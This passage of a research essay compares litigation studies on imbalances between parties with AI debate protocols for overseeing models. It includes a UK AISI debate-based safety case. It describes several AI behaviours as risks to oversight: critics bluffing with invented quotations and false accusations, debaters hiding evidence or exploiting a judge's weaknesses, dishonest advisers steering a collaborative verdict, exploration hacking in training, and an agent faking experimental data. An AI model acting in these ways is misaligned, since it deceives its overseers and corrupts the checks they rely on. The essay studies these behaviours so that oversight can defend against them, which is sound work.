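Finally, repeat players can choose which cases to settle and which to fight. The car manufacturers could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and go to court otherwise. Judges therefore saw a series of cases that favoured manufacturers, and the resulting precedents helped manufacturers in later disputes. A dealer who only wanted compensation had little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of other dealers.

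A one-shotter, someone who rarely goes to court, can gain some of an insurer's expertise by hiring a specialist lawyer. But the lawyer cannot ethically sacrifice one client's case to help the next client, whereas an insurer can sacrifice one of its own cases to help with later ones. Galanter also cites evidence that personal injury lawyers who prepared thoroughly lost money on all but the largest claims.

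Passive courts make all these advantages matter more because they treat both sides as equally able to find and present evidence. In a Detroit landlord-tenant court, judges usually did not question landlords about their claims or explain possible defences to tenants without lawyers, while court staff helped landlords fill in their forms.

A debate protocol in which the developer picks the questions removes some of these advantages, because neither debater can settle weak cases or build up helpful precedents. The advantages of expertise, easier preparation and familiarity with the judge remain. A model trained on thousands of one judge's verdicts is a repeat player facing a one-shotter if its opponent has never met that judge.

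### Win rates on appeal

*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) tested Galanter's prediction on 5,904 decisions by 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Court opinions rarely mention how rich the parties are, so the researchers ranked them by type. They assumed, for example, that companies had more resources than individuals and state governments had more than companies.

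Appeal courts usually uphold the earlier decision, which puts whoever appeals at a disadvantage. To allow for this, Wheeler and colleagues calculated a net advantage, the share of its own appeals that a party wins minus the share its opponents win when they appeal against it. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points for the stronger parties. If each side had brought half the appeals, the stronger side would have won 52.6% of the cases.

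Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, applied the same measure to a random sample of published decisions by the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. They found much larger differences, especially when a government was involved. The table shows the stronger side's net advantage in percentage points.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | State supreme courts | Federal courts of appeals |
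|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Individual | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| State or local government | Individual | 8.4 | 19.5 |
| State or local government | Company | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Federal government | Individual | – | 34.5 |
| Federal government | Company | – | 21.9 |

(The state figures leave out small-town governments and businesses with a single owner.)

These gaps are smaller than those in the AI tournaments. On the Elo scale that Khan and colleagues used, a 52.6% win rate is a lead of about 18 points. If the federal government and individuals each brought half the appeals, the government's advantage would give it 67% of cases, a lead of about 125 points. GPT-3.5's rating rose by more than 200 points when it wrote 16 drafts of each argument instead of one.

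Stronger parties may win because they argue better, because the law favours them, or because they more often deserve to win. Criminal appeals complicate the comparison, since convicted people have every reason to appeal even when their case is weak. But the federal government also had a net advantage over individuals in civil cases, of 26.7 points compared with 43.2 in criminal ones. After Songer and colleagues controlled for criminal cases and the judges' political party, each step up the scale from individual to company to state government to federal government still raised the odds of winning an appeal by 39%.

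Wheeler and colleagues also compared lawyers who worked alone with those in firms, who would tend to have more resources and specialised knowledge. In disputes between private parties, appellants won 41.7% of the time when their lawyer came from a firm and the opponent's worked alone, and 34.7% of the time when the reverse was true.

The type of lawyer mattered most for weaker parties. Against a moderately stronger opponent, they won 29.1% of their appeals when their lawyer worked alone and the opponent had a firm, but 47.8% when they had the firm and the opponent's lawyer worked alone. Against a much stronger opponent, the rates were 25.0% and 27.8%, though these come from only 46 cases. The stronger party still had a net advantage of 5 to 6 points when both sides had the same type of lawyer, so differences in lawyers can't fully explain the stronger party's success.

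The pattern does not hold in every court. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, a 1992 study of the US Supreme Court, found that parties with more resources did not consistently do better. Songer and colleagues report that the results there depended closely on the justices' politics, with poor people doing better when the court was liberal and businesses when it was conservative. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals tended to do better than businesses or the government.

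### Experienced advocates in the Supreme Court

Studies of individual lawyers come closer to measuring a gap between two debaters. In *Repeat players in the Supreme Court* (1995), McGuire compared the experience of the lawyers on each side. Petitioners, the parties asking the court to overturn a decision, won about 65% of cases overall and between 73% and 75% when their lawyer was the more experienced one.

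Experienced lawyers may get better cases. Comparing them with first-timers is also hard, according to SCOTUSblog, partly because the two groups differ in which side they tend to represent. In *Human Capital in Court*, Nelson and Epstein (2022) reduced this problem by looking only at private lawyers who faced the federal government's lawyers, and by matching experienced lawyers with similar first-timers. The experienced lawyers were about 14% more likely to win.

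*The SCOTUS Tournament* (George, Yoon and Gulati, 2025) found a smaller difference in 7,077 cases from 1970 to 2023, argued by 4,599 private lawyers. Lat reports in *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* that first-time advocates for the petitioner won 55.2% of cases against other first-timers and 51.8% against lawyers with more than ten appearances. Experience beyond the tenth appearance also seemed to add little, as lawyers won 56.0% of the time on their tenth appearance and 56.6% on their twenty-fifth or later.

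A few lawyers did much better. Lisa Blatt won 88.9% of her cases for private clients and Paul Clement won 75.8%. Yoon said the data did not show such lawyers picking easier cases, though George thought it would not be surprising if some considered their chances of winning.

Despite its experience, the Solicitor General's office also had a long decline in its win rate, from 80% under President Reagan to 52% under President Obama, according to the National Law Journal. One possible reason is stronger opposition. *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court* (Lazarus, 2008) describes how a small group of expert private lawyers came to dominate arguments before the Court over the preceding two decades.

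Appearances are only a rough measure of skill. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) uses a more direct one, the grades that Justice Harry Blackmun privately gave lawyers for their oral arguments. The side with the better grade was more likely to win, even after controlling for the justices' political leanings. But a lawyer with a strong case may find it easier to impress a judge, so the grades may partly reflect the strength of the case.

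The same problem affects the most suggestive evidence on large gaps. Thomas Marvell read the briefs and arguments in 109 appeals to one state supreme court and judged their quality himself. Wheeler and colleagues report that the two sides seemed about equally good in nearly 40% of the appeals. When one side seemed better, it won almost three-quarters of the time, and it almost always won in the few cases where the difference seemed very large.

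Judges told Marvell that a large imbalance between lawyers was uncommon. Legal training and licensing exclude the least capable advocates, and a client with a case before a state's highest court has good reason to find a competent one. AI debaters have no such minimum, because a developer can pair any two models. The small effects of experience in these courts are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a much larger gap in skill.

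### Why the cases that reach a verdict are unusual

Most disputes never reach a verdict, and those that do are not a random sample. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains how this can distort win rates. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff estimates a 60% chance of winning and so expects to gain $45,000 from a trial. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50% and so expects to lose $65,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those two amounts to a trial.

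With these costs, the two sides will go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. They are unlikely to disagree that much when the law and the facts are clear, so most cases that reach trial are close. If both sides have equal stakes, each side's share of victories should therefore tend towards 50%.

Settlement can hide a large difference in how often each side deserves to win. Suppose landlords are in the right in 90 of 100 disputes. In 80 of those 90, both sides can see that the landlord is right, so they settle. The landlord is right in 10 of the 20 disputes that go to court, so a perfectly accurate court rules for landlords half the time.

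Choosing which cases to take to court can also make a party look more persuasive than it is. Suppose a company faces 100 claims and deserves to win 50 of them. Its experienced lawyers identify 30 of the claims it would lose and settle them. The company then wins 50 of the 70 cases that go to court, or 71%, although its lawyers have not changed any verdicts. Galanter cites figures showing that the Solicitor General approved appeals to the Supreme Court in a tenth of the cases the government could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

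The effect of better advocacy can also fail to show up in verdicts. If both sides know that one has a better lawyer, they will take this into account when they negotiate. That side then gets a better settlement, which isn't counted as a win or a loss.

The net advantage measure corrects for the courts' tendency to uphold earlier decisions, but not for the parties' choices about which cases to appeal. Wheeler and colleagues pointed out that large governments were better than other parties both at winning their own appeals and at defeating appeals brought by opponents. Careful selection of their own appeals can't explain their success at defeating opponents' appeals. But Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that governments may face more hopeless appeals than other parties do, particularly from convicted criminals.

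### When chance assigns the lawyer

If lawyers are assigned cases at random, each should receive a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so differences in results reflect the lawyers. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied felony cases in the Las Vegas area, where the public defender's office assigned cases to its lawyers at random. On average, clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience spent 17% less time in prison than clients of a first-year lawyer.

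Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found larger effects in Philadelphia murder cases. One in five defendants who could not afford a lawyer was randomly assigned a public defender, and the rest received court-appointed private lawyers. Compared with the private lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and expected prison time by 24%.

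In these two studies, the gap between the two sides varies with the defense lawyer, while the prosecution and the court stay much the same. All the defendants had a qualified lawyer, so the effects come from differences between professionals. Pay and support may explain part of the Philadelphia result, because the appointed lawyers received low fees and often worked alone, while public defenders worked in teams.

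Anderson and Heaton also analysed their cases with methods that earlier researchers had used when lawyers were not randomly assigned, and got much smaller estimates of the lawyers' effect. The weak effects found in some court records may therefore be partly due to those methods.

### Randomised offers of a lawyer

Another approach is to offer free lawyers to randomly chosen people and compare their results with those of people who received no offer. This tests a wider gap in representation, since the opponent may have a lawyer while the person without an offer has none.

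Seron and colleagues studied 268 tenants in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (2001). The court issued a final judgment against 22% of the tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without one.

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) found no clear benefit when Harvard law students offered to represent people in appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. About 76% of those who received an offer won, compared with 72% of those who did not, and the offer delayed the decision. The trial had only about 200 participants, so it could not rule out a benefit of ten percentage points or more.

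Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy then studied evictions in two Massachusetts courts. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), 129 tenants in a district court all received advice and help with forms, and a randomly chosen group was also offered full representation. About two-thirds of those offered it kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. But in a randomized trial in a housing court, reported in 2012, an offer of full representation made no clear difference. Tenants in the comparison group could get help from a lawyer who was at the court for the day.

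Later evidence from New York supports the larger estimates. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2023) examines a city programme that introduced free lawyers in some postal areas before others. Tenants who gained a lawyer were less likely to face an eviction warrant and owed less under the court's judgments. The city did not choose the areas at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it shows the effect in a large public programme.

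Three differences between the settings could explain why the results vary:

- **How active the judge is.** Officials who hear unemployment appeals question the parties themselves, so they can bring out facts that a person without a lawyer would not know to mention. A tenant before a passive judge may lose a valid defence by failing to raise it.
- **How hard the question is.** An unemployment appeal may depend on why someone left a job, which the worker can explain. An eviction case can involve repairs, notice periods and claims against the landlord that a tenant may not know exist.
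- **What help the comparison group has.** A full-time lawyer may add little if the other tenants have one for a day. Advice and forms alone did not have the same effect in the district court.

None of the trials varied these features separately. The two eviction trials also differed in their judges, their lawyers and how the legal aid organisations chose clients, so the day lawyers may not explain the different results. If they do, the results would fit the proofs on doubly-efficient debate, in which the weaker side needs only enough resources to do its own part.

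### Who won and who was right

Seron and colleagues found that having a lawyer helped tenants regardless of the merits of their cases. But they had no independent verdict on who should have won, so it is unclear whether lawyers who help more tenants stay in their homes are correcting the court's mistakes or causing new ones. The appeal records and the studies of defence lawyers also lack an independent verdict. A lower murder conviction rate could mean fewer innocent people in prison, more guilty people free, or both.

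Even so, a randomised trial can show that some verdicts must be wrong. In the district court trial, chance decided who received an offer, so about the same share of each group should have deserved to keep their homes. Yet two-thirds of the group with the offer kept their homes, compared with one-third of the group without it. If the correct share was one-half, at least a sixth of the verdicts in each group were wrong. If it was two-thirds, at least a third of the verdicts in the group without the offer were wrong. Whatever the correct share, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 33 percentage points, or an average of about 17% per group.

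This calculation treats each case as having one correct result and ignores chance differences between the groups. Many eviction cases end in a negotiated agreement, and more than one agreement may be fair. But if a debate protocol's verdicts changed by a similar amount when a developer replaced one debater with a stronger one, the same reasoning would show that the protocol was often wrong, even on questions whose answers nobody knew.

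Bail hearings allow a partial check on whether the judge decided correctly. A judge who releases someone is predicting how that person will behave, and the prediction can be tested, but nobody can observe what the people kept in jail would have done if released. *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2023) reports on an experiment in the Pittsburgh area that provided public defenders at some first hearings. When a defender was present, judges required cash bail less often and kept fewer people in jail. The people they released were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but theft arrests rose in the short term. Providing defenders therefore seems to have prevented some unnecessary detention but led to some additional crime.

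Medical negligence claims offer a more direct measure of accuracy. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review the records of 1,452 closed claims and decide whether a medical error had injured the patient. Patients received compensation in 73% of the claims where the doctors found such an error, and received nothing in 72% of the claims where they found an injury but no error. The doctors could have been mistaken, and the study did not compare lawyers of different ability. A similar review of cases with randomly assigned lawyers could show whether stronger representation makes verdicts more accurate or only more favourable to the client.

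## Rules that offset an imbalance between the sides

A developer who runs both debaters can give them equal budgets, or have them switch sides and repeat the debate, if the result is worth the extra computation. Courts can't do either, but they have far more experience than AI developers with other remedies, such as duties to disclose evidence and publicly funded experts. Few people have tried these with AI debaters.

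### Equal debaters and equal budgets

Two copies of one model start with equal skill, but they stay equal only if both keep learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues trained their solver against critics that did not learn. The solver did about as well as it did with no critic, or worse, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside it.

They also matched each player with slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training run, and the solver after about 40%. A developer could use the same test to notice when one debater is improving faster than the other. If the two roles share weights, what the model learns in one may interfere with the other. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory.

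An equal budget has to cover private work as well as speeches. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, every debater had the same word limit, but one that could choose from several private drafts still had an advantage over a copy that wrote only one. Equal budgets also do not guarantee both sides an equal chance of success, because finding a flaw can take far more computation than hiding one.

Whether a debater can reply also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and gave the critic the last word, the critic learned to bluff by making up quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Once the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, although the solver also started using capital letters and making accusations.

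After training, critics prompted to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws behaved the same way as critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solver. They did so because both earned their reward from the solver's losses.

### Swapping sides

Holding each debate twice, with the debaters swapping answers the second time, shows whether the verdict depends on the answer or the debater. Suppose Alice is much more persuasive than Bob, and the question is whether a software update is safe to install. If Alice wins arguing that it is safe and wins again arguing that it is unsafe, the judge has learned nothing about the update, so neither verdict should count. If "safe" wins both times, it won even when Bob had to defend it against Alice, which is better evidence that the update is safe.

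The Elo example from the tournament shows how much this can help, again assuming that arguing for the correct answer is worth 100 Elo points and that the developer accepts an answer only if it wins both debates.

| Alice's lead over Bob | Accuracy of a single debate | Same answer wins both debates | Accuracy when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 54% | 76% |
| 200 | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| 400 | 55% | 19% | 76% |

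The last column stays the same because Alice's extra skill multiplies the odds of a correct verdict in one debate and divides them by the same factor in the other. However, a larger gap in skill leaves more questions unanswered. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If the judge tends to make the same mistake twice, agreement between the verdicts is weaker evidence that they are correct.

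Swapping sides can bring out evidence that only one debater has. Suppose only Alice has read a test log showing that the update sometimes deletes files. She will hide the log when she argues that the update is safe and produce it when she argues that it is unsafe. But if neither debater has found the log, "safe" may win both times, and further debates between them would repeat the mistake. The same could happen if Alice has the log but cares more about getting the update installed than about winning.

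Random assignment of sides also lets researchers measure a skill advantage when nobody knows the right answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then randomly drew opposing arguments by different models and showed them to 20 versions of AI judges.

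The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so a judge who ignored the advocates' skill would have given each about half the verdicts. Even such a judge would have shown an average advantage of about four points by chance, because any departure from 50% counts as an advantage and each pair met only about 100 times before each judge. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

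### Sharing evidence and tools

A developer can address gaps in evidence by giving both debaters the same files and tools. Courts have to rely on the side that holds the evidence to disclose it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which a murder defendant's companion admitted to the killing. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused if it matters to guilt or punishment, but this duty depends on prosecutors recognising such evidence.

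When a party withholds evidence, a court may assume that the evidence is unfavorable to that party. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The judge told the jury to value the missing stones as if they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Courts now call this an adverse inference. Modern US federal rules allow it for lost electronic records only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

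A debate protocol could combine the two rules. The software would log every document a debater opens, let the opponent request any of them, and tell the judge about any refusals. This would be more reliable than relying on the judge to notice a suspicious silence, which the referees in Block and Parker's laboratory experiment failed to do. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with AI debaters.

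Sharing evidence has drawbacks. In the question-answering experiment by Hu and colleagues, giving every agent the same retrieved passages lowered accuracy, perhaps because one misleading passage could then fool them all. One solution would be to let the critic form a view before it sees the prover's documents. A prover could also share thousands of irrelevant files, too many for a critic with a small budget to read.

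Sharing material may do little to offset a gap in skill. In half of their trials, Suttle and Lillis gave both advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the stronger advocate won an average of 61.3% of the time without the summary and 60.9% with it. The summary should have helped weaker advocates catch up if they were losing because they missed the best points, so the stronger advocates' advantage seems to have come mostly from how they used the points.

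### Helping the weaker side

Some legal systems pay for part of the weaker side's case. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the state had charged Glen Burton Ake with murdering a couple and wounding their two children. He behaved so strangely at his first hearing that the judge ordered a psychiatric examination. Doctors found him unfit to stand trial, but six weeks later they declared him fit as long as he kept taking a strong antipsychotic drug.

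Ake's only defence was that he had been insane at the time of the killings. No psychiatrist had examined him on that point, he couldn't afford to hire one, and the trial judge refused to provide one. The law presumed he was sane unless he raised a reasonable doubt, but neither side gave the jury expert evidence about his sanity at the time of the killings, and it convicted him. At sentencing, the prosecution relied on state psychiatrists who said he was dangerous, Ake had no expert to answer them, and the jury sentenced him to death.

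The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the result. It held that if a defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial and he can't afford a psychiatrist, the state must give him access to one. The psychiatrist must examine him and help prepare and present the defence. The same right applies at a death penalty hearing if the state offers psychiatric evidence that the defendant will be dangerous in future.

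The court weighed the defendant's interest in an accurate verdict, the cost to the state, and how much an expert would reduce the risk of error. It required the state to provide only the "basic tools of an adequate defense", not everything a richer defendant could buy.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's had sued Helen Steel and David Morris, two campaigners with very little money, over a leaflet that criticised the company. Legal aid did not cover libel, so they mostly represented themselves against an experienced legal team, with occasional help from volunteer lawyers. The trial lasted 313 days and involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses. Steel and Morris lost, and the damages after an appeal were £40,000.

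The European court ruled that the United Kingdom had violated Steel and Morris's rights to a fair hearing and to freedom of expression. The principle it applied, equality of arms, requires that each side have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage, but not that the sides have equal resources. The trial judge had given Steel and Morris considerable help and latitude, but the court found that neither this nor the volunteers' help could replace sustained representation by an experienced libel lawyer.

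Both courts therefore set a minimum for the weaker side instead of limiting the ratio between the two sides. The proofs on doubly-efficient debate support this approach, since an honest critic that can do its own part of the check wins however much compute its opponent has. But the rulings are about fairness, and neither court measured whether the extra help makes verdicts more accurate.

For AI debaters, the equivalent is to give the critic extra compute until it can perform its role. Nobody has tested this directly, so the case for it is still mostly theoretical. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before anyone relies on a debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A developer could run both checks on questions with known answers, preferably using solutions written by the actual prover.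 It also seems best for the critic to use its compute on its first critique, which brought nearly all the benefit in the results.

Ake had to show that his sanity would matter at trial before he could get an expert, and a critic could ask for more compute on similar terms. The critic would need to know which sub-claims would overturn the conclusion if they were false, but not which one is false. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues already calculates this to choose which sub-claims to check most often. This requirement wouldn't help if an argument had a million steps and all of them were essential, because the critic could make the same request about each one.

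### Changing the judge's task

A judge can also offset a remaining gap between the debaters by putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side. This works in economic models, provided that the judge knows which side is better informed. The rule requires almost no extra resources, but a debater that truly has no evidence may lose.

Neutral experts and more active judges could help when the honest debater doesn't know what evidence to look for. US federal judges may appoint their own expert, whom both parties can question. In a laboratory experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues, referees who controlled the investigation did better when only the party who deserved to lose knew the key fact.

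Experiments with AI judges have been less encouraging. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. In the fictional-worlds experiment, a few fact checks made the judge's verdicts worse. A judge has to know what to ask, and a neutral expert's mistakes can mislead the judge more than a debater's, because the judge has less reason to doubt the expert.

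A panel of judges may help when one debater knows a particular judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's verdicts in several ways. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were slightly larger than that of individual judges. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain.

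AI panels gained much less. Voting did not significantly improve their accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When agreement was optional, a copy that disagreed with the other two usually kept its position, but it switched to theirs more often when it was right (26%) than when it was wrong (18%). Discussion did help panels of seven that combined different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

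The debaters in this study were equally matched and knew nothing about the judges, so the study doesn't show how well a panel resists manipulation. In principle, that depends on whether the judges share a weakness. If a trick fools each of three judges 40% of the time, independently, it fools a majority 35% of the time. If all three always react in the same way, the figure stays at 40%, and the extra judges add expense but no protection. If the trick fools each judge 60% of the time, independently, a majority vote raises the figure to 65%. A debater that trains against the whole panel could also learn what works on most of the judges.

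### Letting the two sides agree

Another option is to stop rewarding one side for defeating the other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two AI advisers expert-level questions and kept the 620 that exactly one adviser answered correctly. The advisers then had up to five turns to find the crux of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. In the debate condition, each had to defend its original answer throughout.

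The advisers worked in two pairs, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker. They were right 62.1% of the time on average after collaborative discussions and 49.2% after debates. They did better after collaboration in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. The gain averaged 21.3 percentage points with GLM and Kimi as advisers, compared with 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude.

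The advisers in this study had different abilities, as real debaters might. Claude and Kimi were the stronger advisers, and together they were right on 64.6% of the questions. A judge who always followed the stronger adviser would therefore have done slightly better than one who used the collaborative protocol. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. When the judge saw each adviser's case separately, with no interaction between the advisers, the judge was right 57.0% of the time, so the debates may have been unusually poor.

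The larger objection is that cooperation depends on the advisers' good faith. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the advisers agreed in the end on about 98% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in all but two of those cases. An adviser that can persuade its partner therefore controls the verdict. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, and more than a third of its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one.

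Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They warn of "agreement traps", in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer, and say that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But a debater still has an incentive to object, while a cooperative adviser may give in to a stronger, dishonest one. The method therefore seems better suited to honest models that make different mistakes than to a strong model that may be lying.

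The table sets out the evidence for each rule and its main cost.

| Rule | Inequality it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, trained together | Skill | AI training runs | The two roles may interfere |
| Equal budgets and turns | Compute | AI experiments on word limits and replies | May leave the critic with too little |
| Swapping sides | Skill | AI experiments, for measurement only | Two debates, and more unanswered questions |
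| Shared files and tools | Evidence | Courts, and one AI experiment that found harm | Shared mistakes, too much material |
| Adverse inference | Evidence | Courts and economic models | May punish honest gaps |
| Extra compute for the critic | Compute | Theory, with a parallel in court rulings | More computation |
| Burden on the better-informed side | Evidence | Courts and economic models | The judge must know which side that is |
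| Panels of judges | Familiarity with one judge | Human and AI experiments, without manipulation | More judging, shared biases |
| Collaboration | Skill | One AI study with honest advisers | Little protection against a liar |

### What a developer would have to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of one based on debate. It describes an AI agent that does research for the company that built it, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent might work for 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then send back a paper. Developers would train it through debate and keep training it during use.

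The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. That share does not rise while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first two claims depend on several assumptions about matched debaters. Both players are the same trained system, and the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, so the developer needs a proof that the estimator requires only a polynomial factor more compute than the prover. Even if such players exist, training has to produce them, and UK AISI found only weak evidence that it could do so in a realistic time.

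The debaters must also use the abilities they have. During training, a model might avoid trying certain strong counterarguments so that training does not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Two copies with equal ability could then behave like a strong prover and a weak critic. The sketch proposes one test, which holds the prover fixed and keeps training the critic. If the prover's reward falls sharply, the critic had not been playing as well as it could. The institute said in 2025 that it did not know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

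Other assumptions are that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, that the questions have stable answers, and that human judges do not make too many systematic mistakes. The sketch suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This would protect an honest debater only if that debater could recognise those questions as well as its opponent could. The protocol must also stop a prover from using a term in different senses for different sub-claims. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

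Before anyone uses the agent's paper, a version of the model trained as a critic would debate it several times, and the paper would have to pass every time. If the critic has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw in each debate, ten debates would expose it 89% of the time. Repetition would not help if the critic lacks evidence. For example, the sketch considers the danger of faked experimental data, which a critic without the original records could miss in all ten debates. The developer would therefore have to show that the critic receives the agent's records and that the agent cannot alter them.
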